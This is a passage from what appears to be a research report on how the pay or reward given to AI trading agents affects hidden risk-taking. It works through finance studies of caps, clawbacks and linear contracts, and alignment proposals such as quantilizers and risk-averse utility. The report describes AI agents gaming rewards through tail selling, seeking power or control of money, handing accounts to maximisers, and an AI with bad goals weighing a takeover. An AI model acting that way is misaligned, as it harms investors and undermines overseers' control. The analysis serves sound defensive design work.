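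Borrowing makes linear pay more expensive. If a $100,000 account could end $100,000 in debt, pay with the same 20% slope would have to start rising from that point, and the manager would earn $40,000 for breaking even. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst possible result gets worse, the cost of motivating the manager without encouraging him to gamble grows without limit, and the amount of effort worth paying for shrinks towards zero. A firm limit on losses makes linear pay cheaper. If the account couldn't fall below $90,000, the manager would earn only $2,000 for breaking even at the same 20% rate.

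These costs matter less when the incentive is a training reward, because a reward is only a number. The developer spends no money to give it and can set it below zero.

Hedge funds offer some evidence on asset-based fees, because most charge a percentage of assets as well as a share of profits. Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Risking or Derisking*, estimated the value of managers' future income from fund data for 1994 to 2015. On average, asset-based fees made up about 40% of that value, profit shares about 30%, and managers' own investments in their funds the rest. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth in reliance on asset-based fees was associated with monthly volatility about 0.24 percentage points lower and a roughly 5% lower probability that the fund would close.

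Yin and Zhang's explanation is that managers want their funds to survive so that they can keep collecting the fee. A manager whose fund collapses loses all later fees as well as that year's, which makes his pay over a career more concave than the annual fee alone. Low volatility by itself would be weak evidence of prudence, since a fund that sells crash insurance also has low volatility until a crash. The lower closure rate is more convincing, though both findings are correlations.

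### When gambling is costly or limited

Barron and colleagues also consider a manager who bears a private cost for gambling that rises in proportion to the gamble's variance. The best contract is then a straight line plus a curved part that matches this cost exactly. The cost cancels whatever the manager would gain from the curve by gambling, so the investor can offer somewhat convex pay without inducing any risk-taking. The contract approaches a straight line as this cost falls toward zero.

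The trouble of hiding a position or the fear of prison might deter a human trader from taking hidden risks. Software has no such deterrent unless someone builds one into its reward, so linear pay seems the better guide for AI agents.

In some other models, the manager must choose from a given family of risks instead of designing any gamble he likes. Barron and colleagues describe Palomino and Prat's 2003 model of money managers this way. This restriction can change which contracts are safe. With the $1,000 bonus for reaching $105,000, a manager whose only gamble was a fair coin toss for $5,000 would collect the bonus half the time and average $500, compared with the $952 he could average by designing his own gamble. An agent that can trade options, or copy them with shares and borrowed money as Lo's second fund did, can choose almost any gamble. Rules about which instruments it may trade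 may not limit that choice much.

The exact timing of the gamble matters less. Barron and colleagues again arrive at a linear contract, under mild conditions, when the manager must choose his gamble before he sees the intermediate result.

Barron and colleagues also show that shifting profits between periods is equivalent to gambling. Suppose an investor pays 20% of each month's profit above $1,000. A manager who makes $1,000 every month earns nothing, while one who books the whole year's $12,000 in June earns $2,200. They cite studies of salespeople who similarly bunched their sales to meet quotas. A trading agent could do it by choosing when to close its positions. Pay that rises in a straight line with profit also removes this incentive, though the investor could instead pay on the year's total.

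### When the manager dislikes risk

For a risk-averse manager, the no-gaming constraint applies to his utility, which leaves more room for convex pay. Suppose he values money by its square root, so that $4,000 is worth only twice as much to him as $1,000. The investor could pay him $250 if the account ends at $50,000, $1,000 at $100,000 and $4,000 at $200,000. This pay is steeply convex in dollars, but his utility rises in proportion to the account, so he has no reason to gamble. A risk-neutral agent with the same contract would toss a coin between zero and $200,000, because the toss pays $2,000 on average and leaving the account at $100,000 pays $1,000. A fee that is safe with cautious people may therefore be unsafe with an AI agent that maximises its average reward.

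Barron and colleagues find that when the floor on pay limits the investor, the best contract for a risk-averse manager makes his utility rise in a straight line with results, over the range of results that suggest too little effort. Above that range, his utility may rise more slowly, because each further increase costs the investor more money. When the floor doesn't matter and the investor only has to offer enough for the manager to accept the job, she balances insurance against incentives, as in older contract theory. Wherever the older solution would make his utility curve upwards, a straight segment replaces the curve.

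A 20% profit share is an option that pays the manager only above break-even. Such option-like pay can even make a risk-averse manager more cautious, an effect associated with a 2000 paper by Carpenter on the options in incentive fees.

The effect depends on how far the account is from the threshold. Suppose the square-root manager's only income is 20% of profits above $100,000. When the account holds $150,000, he can keep a certain $10,000 or gamble on a 75% chance of $20,000, and he slightly prefers the gamble. The concave closure of his utility shows that he will bet the account on reaching $200,000 whenever it holds less than that, and will refuse every fair gamble once it holds more.

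Well above the threshold, the option also makes his pay rise and fall by a larger percentage than the account does. Suppose the account has grown to $300,000 and his share is $40,000. A 10% fall in the account would cost him $6,000, or 15% of his pay. If he were managing his own money, the same fall would cost him only 10%. To keep his income as steady as he would like, he has to run the account at about two-thirds of the risk he would otherwise choose. This argument depends entirely on his risk aversion, so it does not apply to a risk-neutral agent.

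Yin and Zhang note that models of hedge fund pay disagree about whether managers take more or less risk after losses. In some models, managers take more risk when the fund is below its previous peak, because they earn a bonus only if it recovers. In others, they take less, because investors might close the fund and end the asset-based fee. The result depends on how long the manager expects to stay and how close the fund is to closure.

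### Other arguments for linear pay

Diamond (1998) had argued for linear contracts using a simpler model. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, explains that Diamond's agent chooses between no effort and high effort, and for either choice can produce any pattern of results with the right average, with no extra effort. With that much freedom, only a linear contract ties his expected pay to the investor's expected profit. Many nonlinear contracts do equally well in Diamond's model because everyone in it is risk-neutral. Barron and colleagues extend the result to more levels of effort and show that if the investor is even slightly risk-averse, the only optimal contract for a risk-neutral agent is linear.

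Carroll reaches the same shape of pay from different assumptions. His investor knows some of the things the agent can do, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. She judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could leave her with.

In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll gives an example of a principal who knows that her agent can produce 90 on average at a cost to himself of 10. If she pays him a third of the results, this action earns him 30 − 10 = 20. He may have other actions she doesn't know about, but he will only take one if it earns him at least 20. Since she keeps two dollars for every dollar he receives, she is sure of at least 40 on average. A third is the best share she can offer here. When the principal knows of only one action, Carroll's formula for the share is the square root of the ratio of the action's cost to its average output, and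 √(10/90) is 1/3.

Contracts protect the principal less when the agent's share varies with the result than when it is fixed. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 90, and results can range from 0 to 200. A contract that pays the agent three-quarters of everything above 50 gives him 30 for the known action. But if he discovers a gamble that takes no effort and has an 18% chance of producing 200 and otherwise produces nothing, it earns him just over 20 on average and leaves her with less than 16. A contract that pays two-thirds of the first 40 and a fifteenth of the rest also gives him 30 for the known action. If he then finds a way to produce a safe 31 with no effort, he earns almost 21 and she is left with about 10.

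In the model of Barron and colleagues, the agent can add risk but never remove it, so gambling can't cause the second failure. This is why they sometimes recommend strictly concave utility for a risk-averse agent, while Carroll's approach makes utility linear.

Carroll's assumption of unknown actions suits AI agents well, since nobody who connects one to a brokerage account can list every trade it might make. His other assumptions are harder to satisfy. He needs a floor on pay, because without one the investor could sell the whole business to the agent and let the agent keep all the profits and losses. He also rules out large private benefits from bad behaviour, such as stealing the entire output. Both parties must agree on the odds of each outcome of a given action, so his model does not cover an agent that underestimates the chance of a crash. And the guarantee applies to average profit,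 so it does not protect an investor from losing her savings in a bad year.

*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that in Carroll's setting the investor can usually improve her guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. This works only if she believes that randomising protects her against what she doesn't know.

### When performance pay raises hidden risk

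Li and Williams study an owner whose manager can hurt her in two ways. He can take the firm's money for himself and blame the shortfall on bad luck. He can also secretly make a disaster more likely in exchange for a steady premium, much as a seller of crash insurance does, and the owner mistakes the premium for good management.

The usual remedy for theft is to tie the manager's pay closely to the firm's results, so that every dollar he takes costs him about as much as he gains. But this also raises his reward for taking hidden risk. Suppose a disaster would cost the firm $1 million, and the manager values each extra dollar of results at 10 cents. If he raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the firm collects a fair premium of $10,000, which is worth $1,000 to him. His chance of being punished for a disaster also rises by one percentage point, so he will avoid the risk only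 if the punishment would cost him at least $100,000, or 10 cents for each dollar the firm loses.

The same straight-line condition applies here. Pay must fall at least as steeply in a disaster as it rises in good times, so a stronger ordinary incentive requires a heavier punishment.

In Li and Williams's main numerical example, a disaster destroys 0.5 units of the firm's assets. The owner and the manager are equally risk-averse, so an owner who ignored hidden risk would split the loss almost equally, taking 0.25 units from the manager's account. An owner who wants to stop the manager from raising the risk has to take 0.488 units, nearly the whole loss, and pays him slightly more in normal times to make up for this.

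Li and Williams describe the deduction as a clawback. It works better than the clawbacks Foster and Young considered because Li and Williams's manager has a balance of deferred pay and can borrow against it, so there is always something to deduct from. A manager with guaranteed minimum pay could not be punished this way once his balance ran out.

Even so, the owner sometimes tolerates hidden risk. In the first version of the model, she does so only if the firm has almost no growth prospects or if she is much less risk-averse than the manager. In a second version, with different preferences, her choice depends on the manager's stake in the firm's future. If his stake is small, she needs very steep pay to prevent theft. Deterring hidden risk as well would cost too much, so she lets him gamble. His stake tends to shrink over time, and when Li and Williams simulated two million firms, most of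 them drifted towards the high-risk regime.

The steep pay in this model exists to prevent theft. An AI agent with no use for stolen money doesn't need steep pay, so its owner could avoid the conflict by making its pay less sensitive to results. A developer who trains an agent to maximise returns gives it steep pay anyway, and must make the penalty for a disaster just as steep.

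## What capping the upside does and does not prevent

A cap on pay seems likely to deter long-shot bets but not tail selling, and some simple arithmetic largely confirms it.

### Three strategies with the same average

The following example is this report's own. A fund starts the year with $100 and pays its risk-neutral agent 20% of any profit, and never less than zero. The agent can choose between three strategies, each of which earns $5 on average:

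- The safe strategy earns $5 for certain.
- The long shot has a 10% chance of gaining $95 and otherwise loses $5.
- Tail selling has a 95% chance of gaining $10 and otherwise loses $90.

Without a cap, the safe strategy pays the agent $1, while each gamble pays it $1.90 on average. The investor keeps $4 on average if the agent plays it safe and $3.10 if it gambles.

Suppose she caps the agent's pay at $2. The long shot used to pay $19 when it succeeded and now pays $2, so its average falls to 20 cents. Tail selling never paid more than $2, so the agent still earns $1.90 from it, and it's now by far the agent's best choice.

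A $1 cap makes tail selling less attractive than a safe strategy that earns a certain $5, because the safe strategy still pays the agent $1 and tail selling now pays 95 cents on average. But very little honest work produces the same profit every year. Suppose the agent's best honest strategy is to research companies, which earns either nothing or $10 with equal chance. The average profit is still $5, but the agent collects its $1 only half the time, for an average of 50 cents, so it again makes more by tail selling.

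The last column of the table shows a different kind of pay, 1% of the fund's final value with a cap of $1.05.

| Strategy | 20% of profit, no cap | 20% of profit, cap of $2 | 20% of profit, cap of $1 | 1% of final value, cap of $1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| Variable honest work | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.025 |
| Long shot | $1.90 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.96 |
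| Tail selling | $1.90 | $1.90 | $0.95 | about $1.00 |

A more cautious agent wouldn't necessarily behave better under the profit share. Tail selling and variable honest work both pay the agent the same bonus in a good year and nothing in a bad year, whether the fund earned nothing or lost $90. But tail selling has a good year 95% of the time, and honest work only half the time. Any agent that likes more pay will therefore prefer tail selling to this kind of honest work, however much it dislikes risk.

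### Which gamble a capped agent prefers

The concave closure, a string pulled tight over the graph of the pay schedule, shows which gamble the agent would choose if it could design its own. Suppose the fund stands at $100 and can end anywhere between zero and $200. Without a cap, the best fair gamble is a coin toss between $200 and nothing, which pays the agent $10 on average. If pay is capped at $2, the agent has no reason to aim higher than $110. Its best gamble is then a form of tail selling, with a 90.9% chance of reaching $110 and a 9.1% chance of losing everything, which pays it $1.82 on average.

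The cap cuts the chance of ruin from 50% to 9.1%, and a cap of $1 would cut it to 4.8%, because the agent would only need to reach $105. But the risk also becomes harder to notice, because ruin takes 11 years on average to happen at a 9.1% chance each year, and 21 years at 4.8%.

McCoy, the trader imagined by Noe and Young, could double his bonus of about $5 million a year by selling options with a 10% chance of wiping out his fund instead of 5%. A $5 million cap would remove his reason to double the risk but would not affect his original strategy.

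A cap deters the long shot by limiting the agent's pay from large gains. Tail selling depends on the pay floor, which spares the agent the cost of a crash. Pay also has to fall with losses to deter both gambles. In the example with variable honest work and a cap of $2, tail selling stops being more profitable than honest work only if the crash costs the agent $18, which is 20% of the fund's $90 loss. With a cap of $1, a penalty of $9 is enough. A tighter cap therefore reduces the collateral that someone would have to post for the agent but doesn't eliminate it.

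### A cap on pay that falls with losses

An agent that receives 1% of the fund's final value is already paid less when the fund loses money. Without a cap, it earns $1.05 on average from every strategy in the table, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. If its pay is capped at $1.05, profit above $5 earns it nothing, while a crash still cuts its pay to 10 cents. The agent then prefers safe work to variable honest work, and prefers both to either gamble. This schedule satisfies the no-gaming constraint because its slope never rises.

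However, the safe strategy pays the agent only slightly more than tail selling. The difference is under 5 cents, so even a modest side benefit from reporting a $10 profit, such as attracting new clients, could reverse the agent's choice. Tail selling, which earns the investor $5 on average in this example, also pays the agent a quarter of a cent more than leaving the fund in cash, so an agent with no honest way to make money would choose it. If the options were fairly priced, with a 90% chance of gaining $10 and a 10% chance of losing $90, the agent would earn 95.5 cents from selling them and $1 from leaving the fund in cash.

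The cap also weakens the incentive to work. Honest work with variable results adds 5 cents to the agent's average pay without a cap, but only 2.5 cents with one. If the agent already has a guaranteed profit of $5 and finds a way to raise it to $8, the capped fee gives it no reason to do so.

An agent well above the cap has little reason to protect the extra profit. If its fund stands at $150, it loses nothing by taking a gamble that can't bring the fund below $105. It could also delay booking a profit until January, when a new annual cap applies.

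### Where to set the cap

The investor wants to set the cap at exactly the level the agent can reach through honest work, but that level changes with interest rates and market conditions, and the agent may know it better than she does. The harm from setting the cap at the wrong level depends on how the agent is paid.

Suppose interest rates fall and the safe strategy earns $2 instead of $5. Tail selling now has a 92% chance of gaining $10 and an 8% chance of losing $90, which also averages $2. Under the profit share with a cap of $1, the safe strategy pays the agent 40 cents and tail selling pays an average of 92 cents. Under the 1% fee with a cap of $1.05, the safe strategy pays $1.02 and tail selling pays an average of about 97 cents. Both caps are now too high, but only the profit share pays the agent more on average for tail selling than for the safe strategy.

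If the investor sets the cap on the 1% fee much too high, it never takes effect, and the agent is again indifferent between strategies with the same average return. If she sets it too low, at $1 for example, the agent earns as much by leaving the money alone as by working. I think setting it too low is the safer mistake, because she can see that an account earns nothing but can't easily see tail selling.

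A reader of the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* similarly suggests a pass mark, with no reward beyond it, for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Good teachers who expect to pass comfortably then don't need to teach to the test, though bad teachers still do. This works only if the good teachers care somewhat about real learning and their results are steady enough to clear the mark. A capped agent faces the same difficulty when the results of honest work vary.

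### Economic models of bonus caps

The best-developed model of how a cap affects gambling gives more reason for optimism than this example. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016), in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers’ Risk-Taking*, treat a banker's bonus as a *call option* on the bank's earnings, which pays the amount by which earnings exceed an agreed level and nothing if they fall short. Such an option is worth more when earnings vary more, so a risk-neutral banker whose bonus is uncapped wants more volatility unless changing the bank's risk costs him something.

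A cap takes away everything above a certain level of earnings, as if the banker had sold a second call option back to the bank. For a single bonus, the value is

k · A · [C(1) − C(1 + M/(k · A))],

where k is his share of the profits, A is the bank's starting equity, M is the cap, and C(K) is the price of an option that pays when equity grows by more than a factor of K. More volatility raises the value of both options. With a tight enough cap, the option he has given up gains more than the one he keeps, so he would rather take less risk. At an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the standard option formula puts the turning point for a one-year bonus at a cap that takes effect once profits reach about 15% of equity.

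Deferring the bonus can't have this effect on a risk-neutral banker, because he still holds an option and gains from volatility however long he waits.

Jokivuolle and colleagues used data on 85 US banks and their chief executives' pay in 2004–2006 to simulate capping each executive's bonus at his salary, similar to the cap in European Union rules. They assumed that each executive had already chosen his preferred volatility, and inferred from this how difficult he would find it to change. In the simulation, the cap reduced volatility by 13% on average. Some banks saw no reduction and others saw volatility eliminated completely, because the cap cut deeply into very large bonuses and often left moderate ones untouched. The cap also failed to reduce risk at some of the riskiest banks, where volatility was difficult to change. Raising salaries to compensate for lost bonuses did not undo the effect.

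We can learn little about tail selling from these results, because the banker in the model can only turn overall volatility up or down. In the main version, the bank's equity never reaches zero. Jokivuolle and colleagues found similar results in versions with sudden jumps and skewed earnings, but even there the banker can't design a trade that makes a small profit almost every year and occasionally ruins the bank. In the earlier example, a $1.90 cap appears to work against even coin tosses around a $5 profit, because none of them pays the agent more than the safe strategy does, but tail selling still pays it about $1.81.

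The main simulation also keeps the banker's share of profits fixed, but a bank could respond to a cap by paying staff a larger share of profits below the cap to keep them motivated.

Evidence from a real cap also suggests considering different kinds of risk separately. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that under strict banking regulation, more convex pay may have little effect on tail risk but can still encourage managers to take more systematic risk (exposure to the market as a whole).

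In *The Case for Intervening in Bankers’ Pay*, Thanassoulis (2012) also argues for limiting bonuses, but because of how banks compete for talented staff rather than because of gambling. Banks prefer bonuses to fixed wages because bonuses shrink in bad years and wages don't. But when one bank offers more, its rivals have to pay more too, which makes them more likely to fail. He proposes limiting the share of a bank's balance sheet that can go to bonuses, though he finds that strict caps on bonuses would destroy value and make banks more likely to fail.

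In later work, Thanassoulis estimates that cutting pay at the Swiss bank UBS by 20% in 2009 would have been equivalent to raising its core capital by more than 1.5 percentage points. Thanassoulis argues that no single bank can achieve this by capping its own pay, because the benefit comes from lowering pay across the market. This argument hardly applies to AI agents, because an investor doesn't have to outbid anyone for a language model that thousands of customers can use at once.

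### Bounded goals

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, includes an idea similar to the cap. Some researchers have hoped that an AI would behave less extremely if its utility had an upper bound, so that no outcome could be worth more than a fixed amount to it.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the fund reaches $110 and zero otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability of reaching $110, which is 95% with tail selling, 50% with variable honest work, 10% with the long shot and zero with the safe strategy. The agent therefore chooses tail selling, which could lose $90, even though it gains nothing from exceeding $110.

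A more capable agent may also put great effort into making success slightly more certain. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that is supposed to make exactly one million paperclips never stops acquiring resources, because it can always use them to check its count again. Similarly, an agent that has reached its profit target could keep seeking money or control to protect that profit.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a smoother kind of bound. It recommends training AIs to place less value on each additional dollar they receive, following the formula

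u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α measures how risk-averse it is. Utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63 to the AI and $200 is worth 0.86. The purpose is to make it cheap to buy the cooperation of an AI with bad goals. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of a payment worth about $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the world.

Forethought acknowledges that the agent's preference for likely payoffs has a drawback. An AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Tail selling also appeals to such an AI because it offers a small but almost certain gain.

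A bound also does little to discourage gambling if it is far above the sums at stake. Forethought describes an AI with bounded utility and α at 0.000001 that is approximately indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. In a Robinhood account holding a few hundred dollars, this agent would gamble almost exactly like a risk-neutral one.

The agent's choice also depends on whether it is risk-averse about its own pay or about the whole fund. If it cares about its own pay under the uncapped 20% profit share, it prefers the safe strategy to tail selling only if its second dollar is worth less than a nineteenth of its first. If it applies Forethought's formula to the whole $100 fund, with α at 0.01, it ranks both kinds of honest work above both gambles. Its expected utility is 0.650 from the safe strategy and 0.639 from tail selling. This is again because losing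 $90 of the fund now lowers the agent's utility.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Unlike the agent with a $110 target, a satisficer that accepts any strategy with an average profit of at least $5 doesn't seek out tail selling. But it has no reason to avoid tail selling either, because all four strategies in the example meet its standard.

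*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a more careful version. Its agent aims for an average result within an acceptable range on one or more measures, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of achieving this. An investor could include the size of the worst loss among those criteria. The agent would then avoid tail selling, as long as it could recognise how large that loss might be.

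The level of the target also matters. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learner that tries out options while comparing its results with a target, and finds that it keeps exploring when the target is too high. An agent whose owner demands an unattainable return might similarly keep switching strategies. If it judges them by short records, it could easily settle on tail selling, which seems to deliver returns that honest strategies can't.

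There is also an old objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a system that pursues the highest possible profit will usually make enough. A satisficing trading agent could, for example, hand the account to a bot that only maximises returns. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a more formal concern by including satisficing among the decision rules in its analysis of power-seeking, the tendency to favour choices that keep many options open. For an agent with a brokerage account, that could mean keeping control of the money.

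### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a more precise way to restrain a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea with an abstract, which uses the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, for example the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks those actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10%, in proportion to the original weights.

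A quantilizer's main advantage is that it limits hidden harm. If it picks from the top fraction q of the base distribution, it can choose any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Picking from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected hidden cost by at most ten, and picking from the top 1% by at most a hundred.

Suppose human traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 strategies, ten of which are disguised tail selling. Each of those ten has a 5% chance of losing $90, an average loss of $4.50. The ranking leaves this loss out, so the ten rank highest. An agent that imitates the traders picks one of them 1% of the time, for an average hidden loss of 4.5 cents. A maximiser always picks one, so its average hidden loss is the full $4.50. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of strategies picks one 10% of the time, for an average hidden loss of 45 cents.

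Random choice helps here because the misleading records cluster at the top. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes this point about agents whose reward readings are sometimes false. Its quantilising agent picks randomly among states with high observed reward, and its losses approach zero when false readings are rare. Random choice would not help if the false readings were scattered at random.

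*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that narrowing the slice a quantilizer samples from seems to improve its performance while increasing the risk, possibly until it fails suddenly. In the example, narrowing the slice from 10% to 1% leaves only the ten disguised tail sellers, so the quantilizer behaves exactly like the maximiser. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. This is a serious problem in finance, where selling covered calls is common. If a tenth of the human strategies were tail selling, even the 10% quantilizer would always choose it.

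The base distribution also weakens a common answer to the objection that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximiser. According to MIRI, a quantilizer could avoid this if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But in 2026, ordinary customers hand their accounts to bots that seek high returns.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that the mathematical guarantee holds when the measured reward can overstate true performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. Tail selling fits this condition because its record overstates its true performance. If the measured reward can also understate performance by any amount, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

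Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks in which maximising the stated reward leads to bad behaviour. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitating human players only on the hopping task, and only when they drew from the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. So quantilizing seems to help against a badly chosen reward, but it may not be worth the effort if there are good human examples to copy.

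Trading also involves many decisions in a row, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent draws each of ten daily trades from the top 10%, it can make a particular sequence of trades up to ten billion times as likely as it would be without that restriction. Lo's second fund reproduced the sale of a put option through a series of ordinary share trades. A quantilizer that checks only whether each trade looks normal could build the same position.

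*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy with a reasonable amount of computation. But it assumes that the hidden harms of different decisions are independent, whereas each of Lo's trades is harmless on its own and dangerous only in combination with the others. An investor could instead have the agent quantilize over complete strategies, if she had a reliable sample of them. Training a language model to do this is an open problem, according to one of the people behind the risk-aversion proposal, in a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter.

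## What changes in human pay did to risk-taking

The largest real trial of a bonus cap began in January 2014, when European Union rules limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The rules covered senior managers, traders and other staff whose decisions could endanger a bank. They limited the ratio of bonus to fixed pay but not the total, so a bank could still pay a large bonus if it also paid a large enough salary.

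### How banks responded to the European cap

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, followed the executives of 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. They used the banks' pay reports to find each executive's maximum bonus, and compared executives whose 2013 contracts exceeded the limit of 200% of fixed pay with those whose contracts already complied. Only 24 executives, at nine banks, were over the limit, and their maximum bonus averaged about 4.3 times their fixed pay.

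The banks quickly brought nearly all of the executives under the limit by raising their fixed pay and cutting their maximum bonus. The executives' expected pay didn't change significantly, and neither did the link between their bonuses and their bank's share returns.

Suppose an executive had a salary of €1 million and a maximum bonus of €4.3 million, of which he expected to receive 60%. His expected pay was €3.58 million. The bank can comply with the 200% limit and keep his expected pay the same by offering a salary of about €1.63 million and a bonus of up to €3.25 million. He now gains less from a successful gamble, but he also loses less from a disaster that wipes out his bonus, because more of his pay is salary, which nobody can claw back.

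Colonnello and colleagues found no sign that the cap made the affected banks safer. The volatility of their shares didn't change significantly, and the price of insuring their debt against default rose relative to the price of insuring their governments' debt. Their shares became more sensitive to the market as a whole, and by two estimates the banks became more vulnerable to a market crash. A third estimate, of how much a bank's distress would endanger the rest of the financial system, didn't change significantly.

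Default insurance and crash estimates come closer to measuring tail risk than volatility does, because they concern rare, large losses. But they depend on market prices, so they would probably miss a risk that investors hadn't noticed.

The evidence in *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) that risk rose is also weak. It comes from nine banks affected by the cap, and a simple comparison of averages before and after the cap shows no significant change in risk. The increase appears only after adjusting for differences between banks and for conditions in each country and year. An earlier draft of the paper reported that bank shares moved less closely with the market after the cap, which is hard to reconcile with the later result. The published version calls the evidence "only suggestive" and concludes that bank risk did not fall, which seems about as much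 as the data can support.

If risk did rise, the higher salaries may explain it. A risk-averse executive with a larger guaranteed income can afford to be less careful.

British data show a similar shift in pay. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reviews the evidence, including a study of staff at major UK banks between 2014 and 2019. Compared with their colleagues, employees whose bonuses approached the cap of 200% of fixed pay had faster salary growth the next year, slower bonus growth, and about the same growth in total pay. Only around 4% of those receiving bonuses were that close to the cap. Harris and colleagues say the data are too limited for any study to have clearly identified how the cap affected individual employees' risk-taking.

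### Britain removes the cap

Britain abolished its version of the bonus cap in October 2023. Kwasi Kwarteng had announced the change as chancellor the year before, complaining that the cap "never capped total remuneration" (Jones, 2023, *Regulators remove banker bonus cap*).

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority explained their decision in the FCA's *PS23/15* (2023). They wanted to undo the growth in fixed pay and have more of bankers' pay in a form that regulators could require banks to defer, cancel or claw back. After feedback on the original timetable, the Bank of England applied the change to bonus years already under way on 31 October. The law firm CMS says this let banks restructure pay sooner and gave them more room to cut costs in a downturn.

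Some evidence supports relying on deferral instead. Colonnello and colleagues cite a study by Kleymenova and Tuna of an earlier UK rule that made banks defer bonuses and tie their release to performance. The rule contributed to a fall in systemic risk, though it may have made chief executives harder to keep. The staff blog Bank Underground reports some evidence that deferral requirements also raised bankers' total pay, perhaps because people want compensation for waiting.

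Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how removing the cap affected risk-taking. Any effect would be hard to detect, since few employees were near the 200% limit.

### Experiments with caps and malus

In a laboratory, no employer can raise salaries to make up for a cap. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, first asked participants to invest a hypothetical inheritance in one of several assets. The participants then made the same kind of choice for an imaginary bank, this time for a small cash bonus. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of three pay schemes:

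- Under proportional pay, the bonus rose in line with any gain, and losses cost the participant nothing.
- Under capped pay, the bonus worked the same way up to a maximum.
- Under malus, participants received the proportional bonus only if the investment also avoided failure in the following period.

People with proportional pay took more risk for the bank than they had with their own inheritance. Those with pay that was capped or subject to malus were less likely than the proportional group to choose high-risk assets.

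This supports the theory that caps deter long-shot bets. The riskiest assets in the experiment offered large gains with a low probability, and nobody could try tail selling, which earns a small, steady profit while exposing the bank to ruin. The test of malus has the same limitation. If an asset has a 20% chance of success in each period, requiring it to succeed twice cuts the chance of a bonus to 4%. For a strategy with a 95% chance of success, the chance of a bonus would still be about 90%, so one extra period would hardly discourage tail selling.

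Harris and colleagues then paid the bonus only if the investment reached a high target. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. One of the safer assets had an 85% chance of earning the bank £2 million, but the target was £5 million. Anyone who wanted a bonus had to choose a riskier asset, whether or not their bonus was capped.

The experiment also measured effort. Participants could reveal up to 24 more assets, one for each tedious arithmetic problem they solved correctly. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues report in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices* how many problems participants attempted.

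| Pay scheme | Average attempts | Median attempts | Made no attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 9 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 6 | 19.3% |
| Malus | 10.3 | 9 | 6.8% |

A cap reduces the reward for finding a better investment, so it makes sense that people would put in less work. But each group had fewer than 60 members, and the 19.3% who made no attempt under the cap were eleven people, compared with five under proportional pay and four under malus.

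In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane studied bonuses that depended on beating other participants. People took more risk when competing, and the cap and malus did much less to restrain them. They took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss. The cap in this experiment was stricter than the European rule because it limited total pay as well as the bonus.

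### Fund managers below their bonus threshold

Hedge funds provide better evidence of how professionals respond when a bonus is out of reach, as it is when a fund falls below its high-water mark. *Bad Bets* (De Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef, 2013) examines what managers do in that position, using data on 3,845 hedge funds from 1994 to 2006.

Funds below their high-water marks could differ from other funds simply because they have worse managers. To separate the effect of pay from the effect of skill, de Figueiredo and colleagues used market movements that pushed some investment strategies further below their marks than others. They also compared each fund with itself over time.

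Funds below their high-water mark were 15% below it on average. A fund that far below took about 50% more risk, and its returns fell by 2.3 percentage points. De Figueiredo and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of that fall to bad risks and the rest to reduced effort. These managers were therefore taking gambles that made their investors worse off on average, rather than accepting more risk in exchange for higher expected returns.

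Managers far below the mark took less risk than those moderately below it, and performed better. In the model, this is because recovery had become so unlikely that a costly gamble was no longer worthwhile. But de Figueiredo and colleagues measure risk from returns, so they can't rule out that some of these managers had switched to selling crash insurance.

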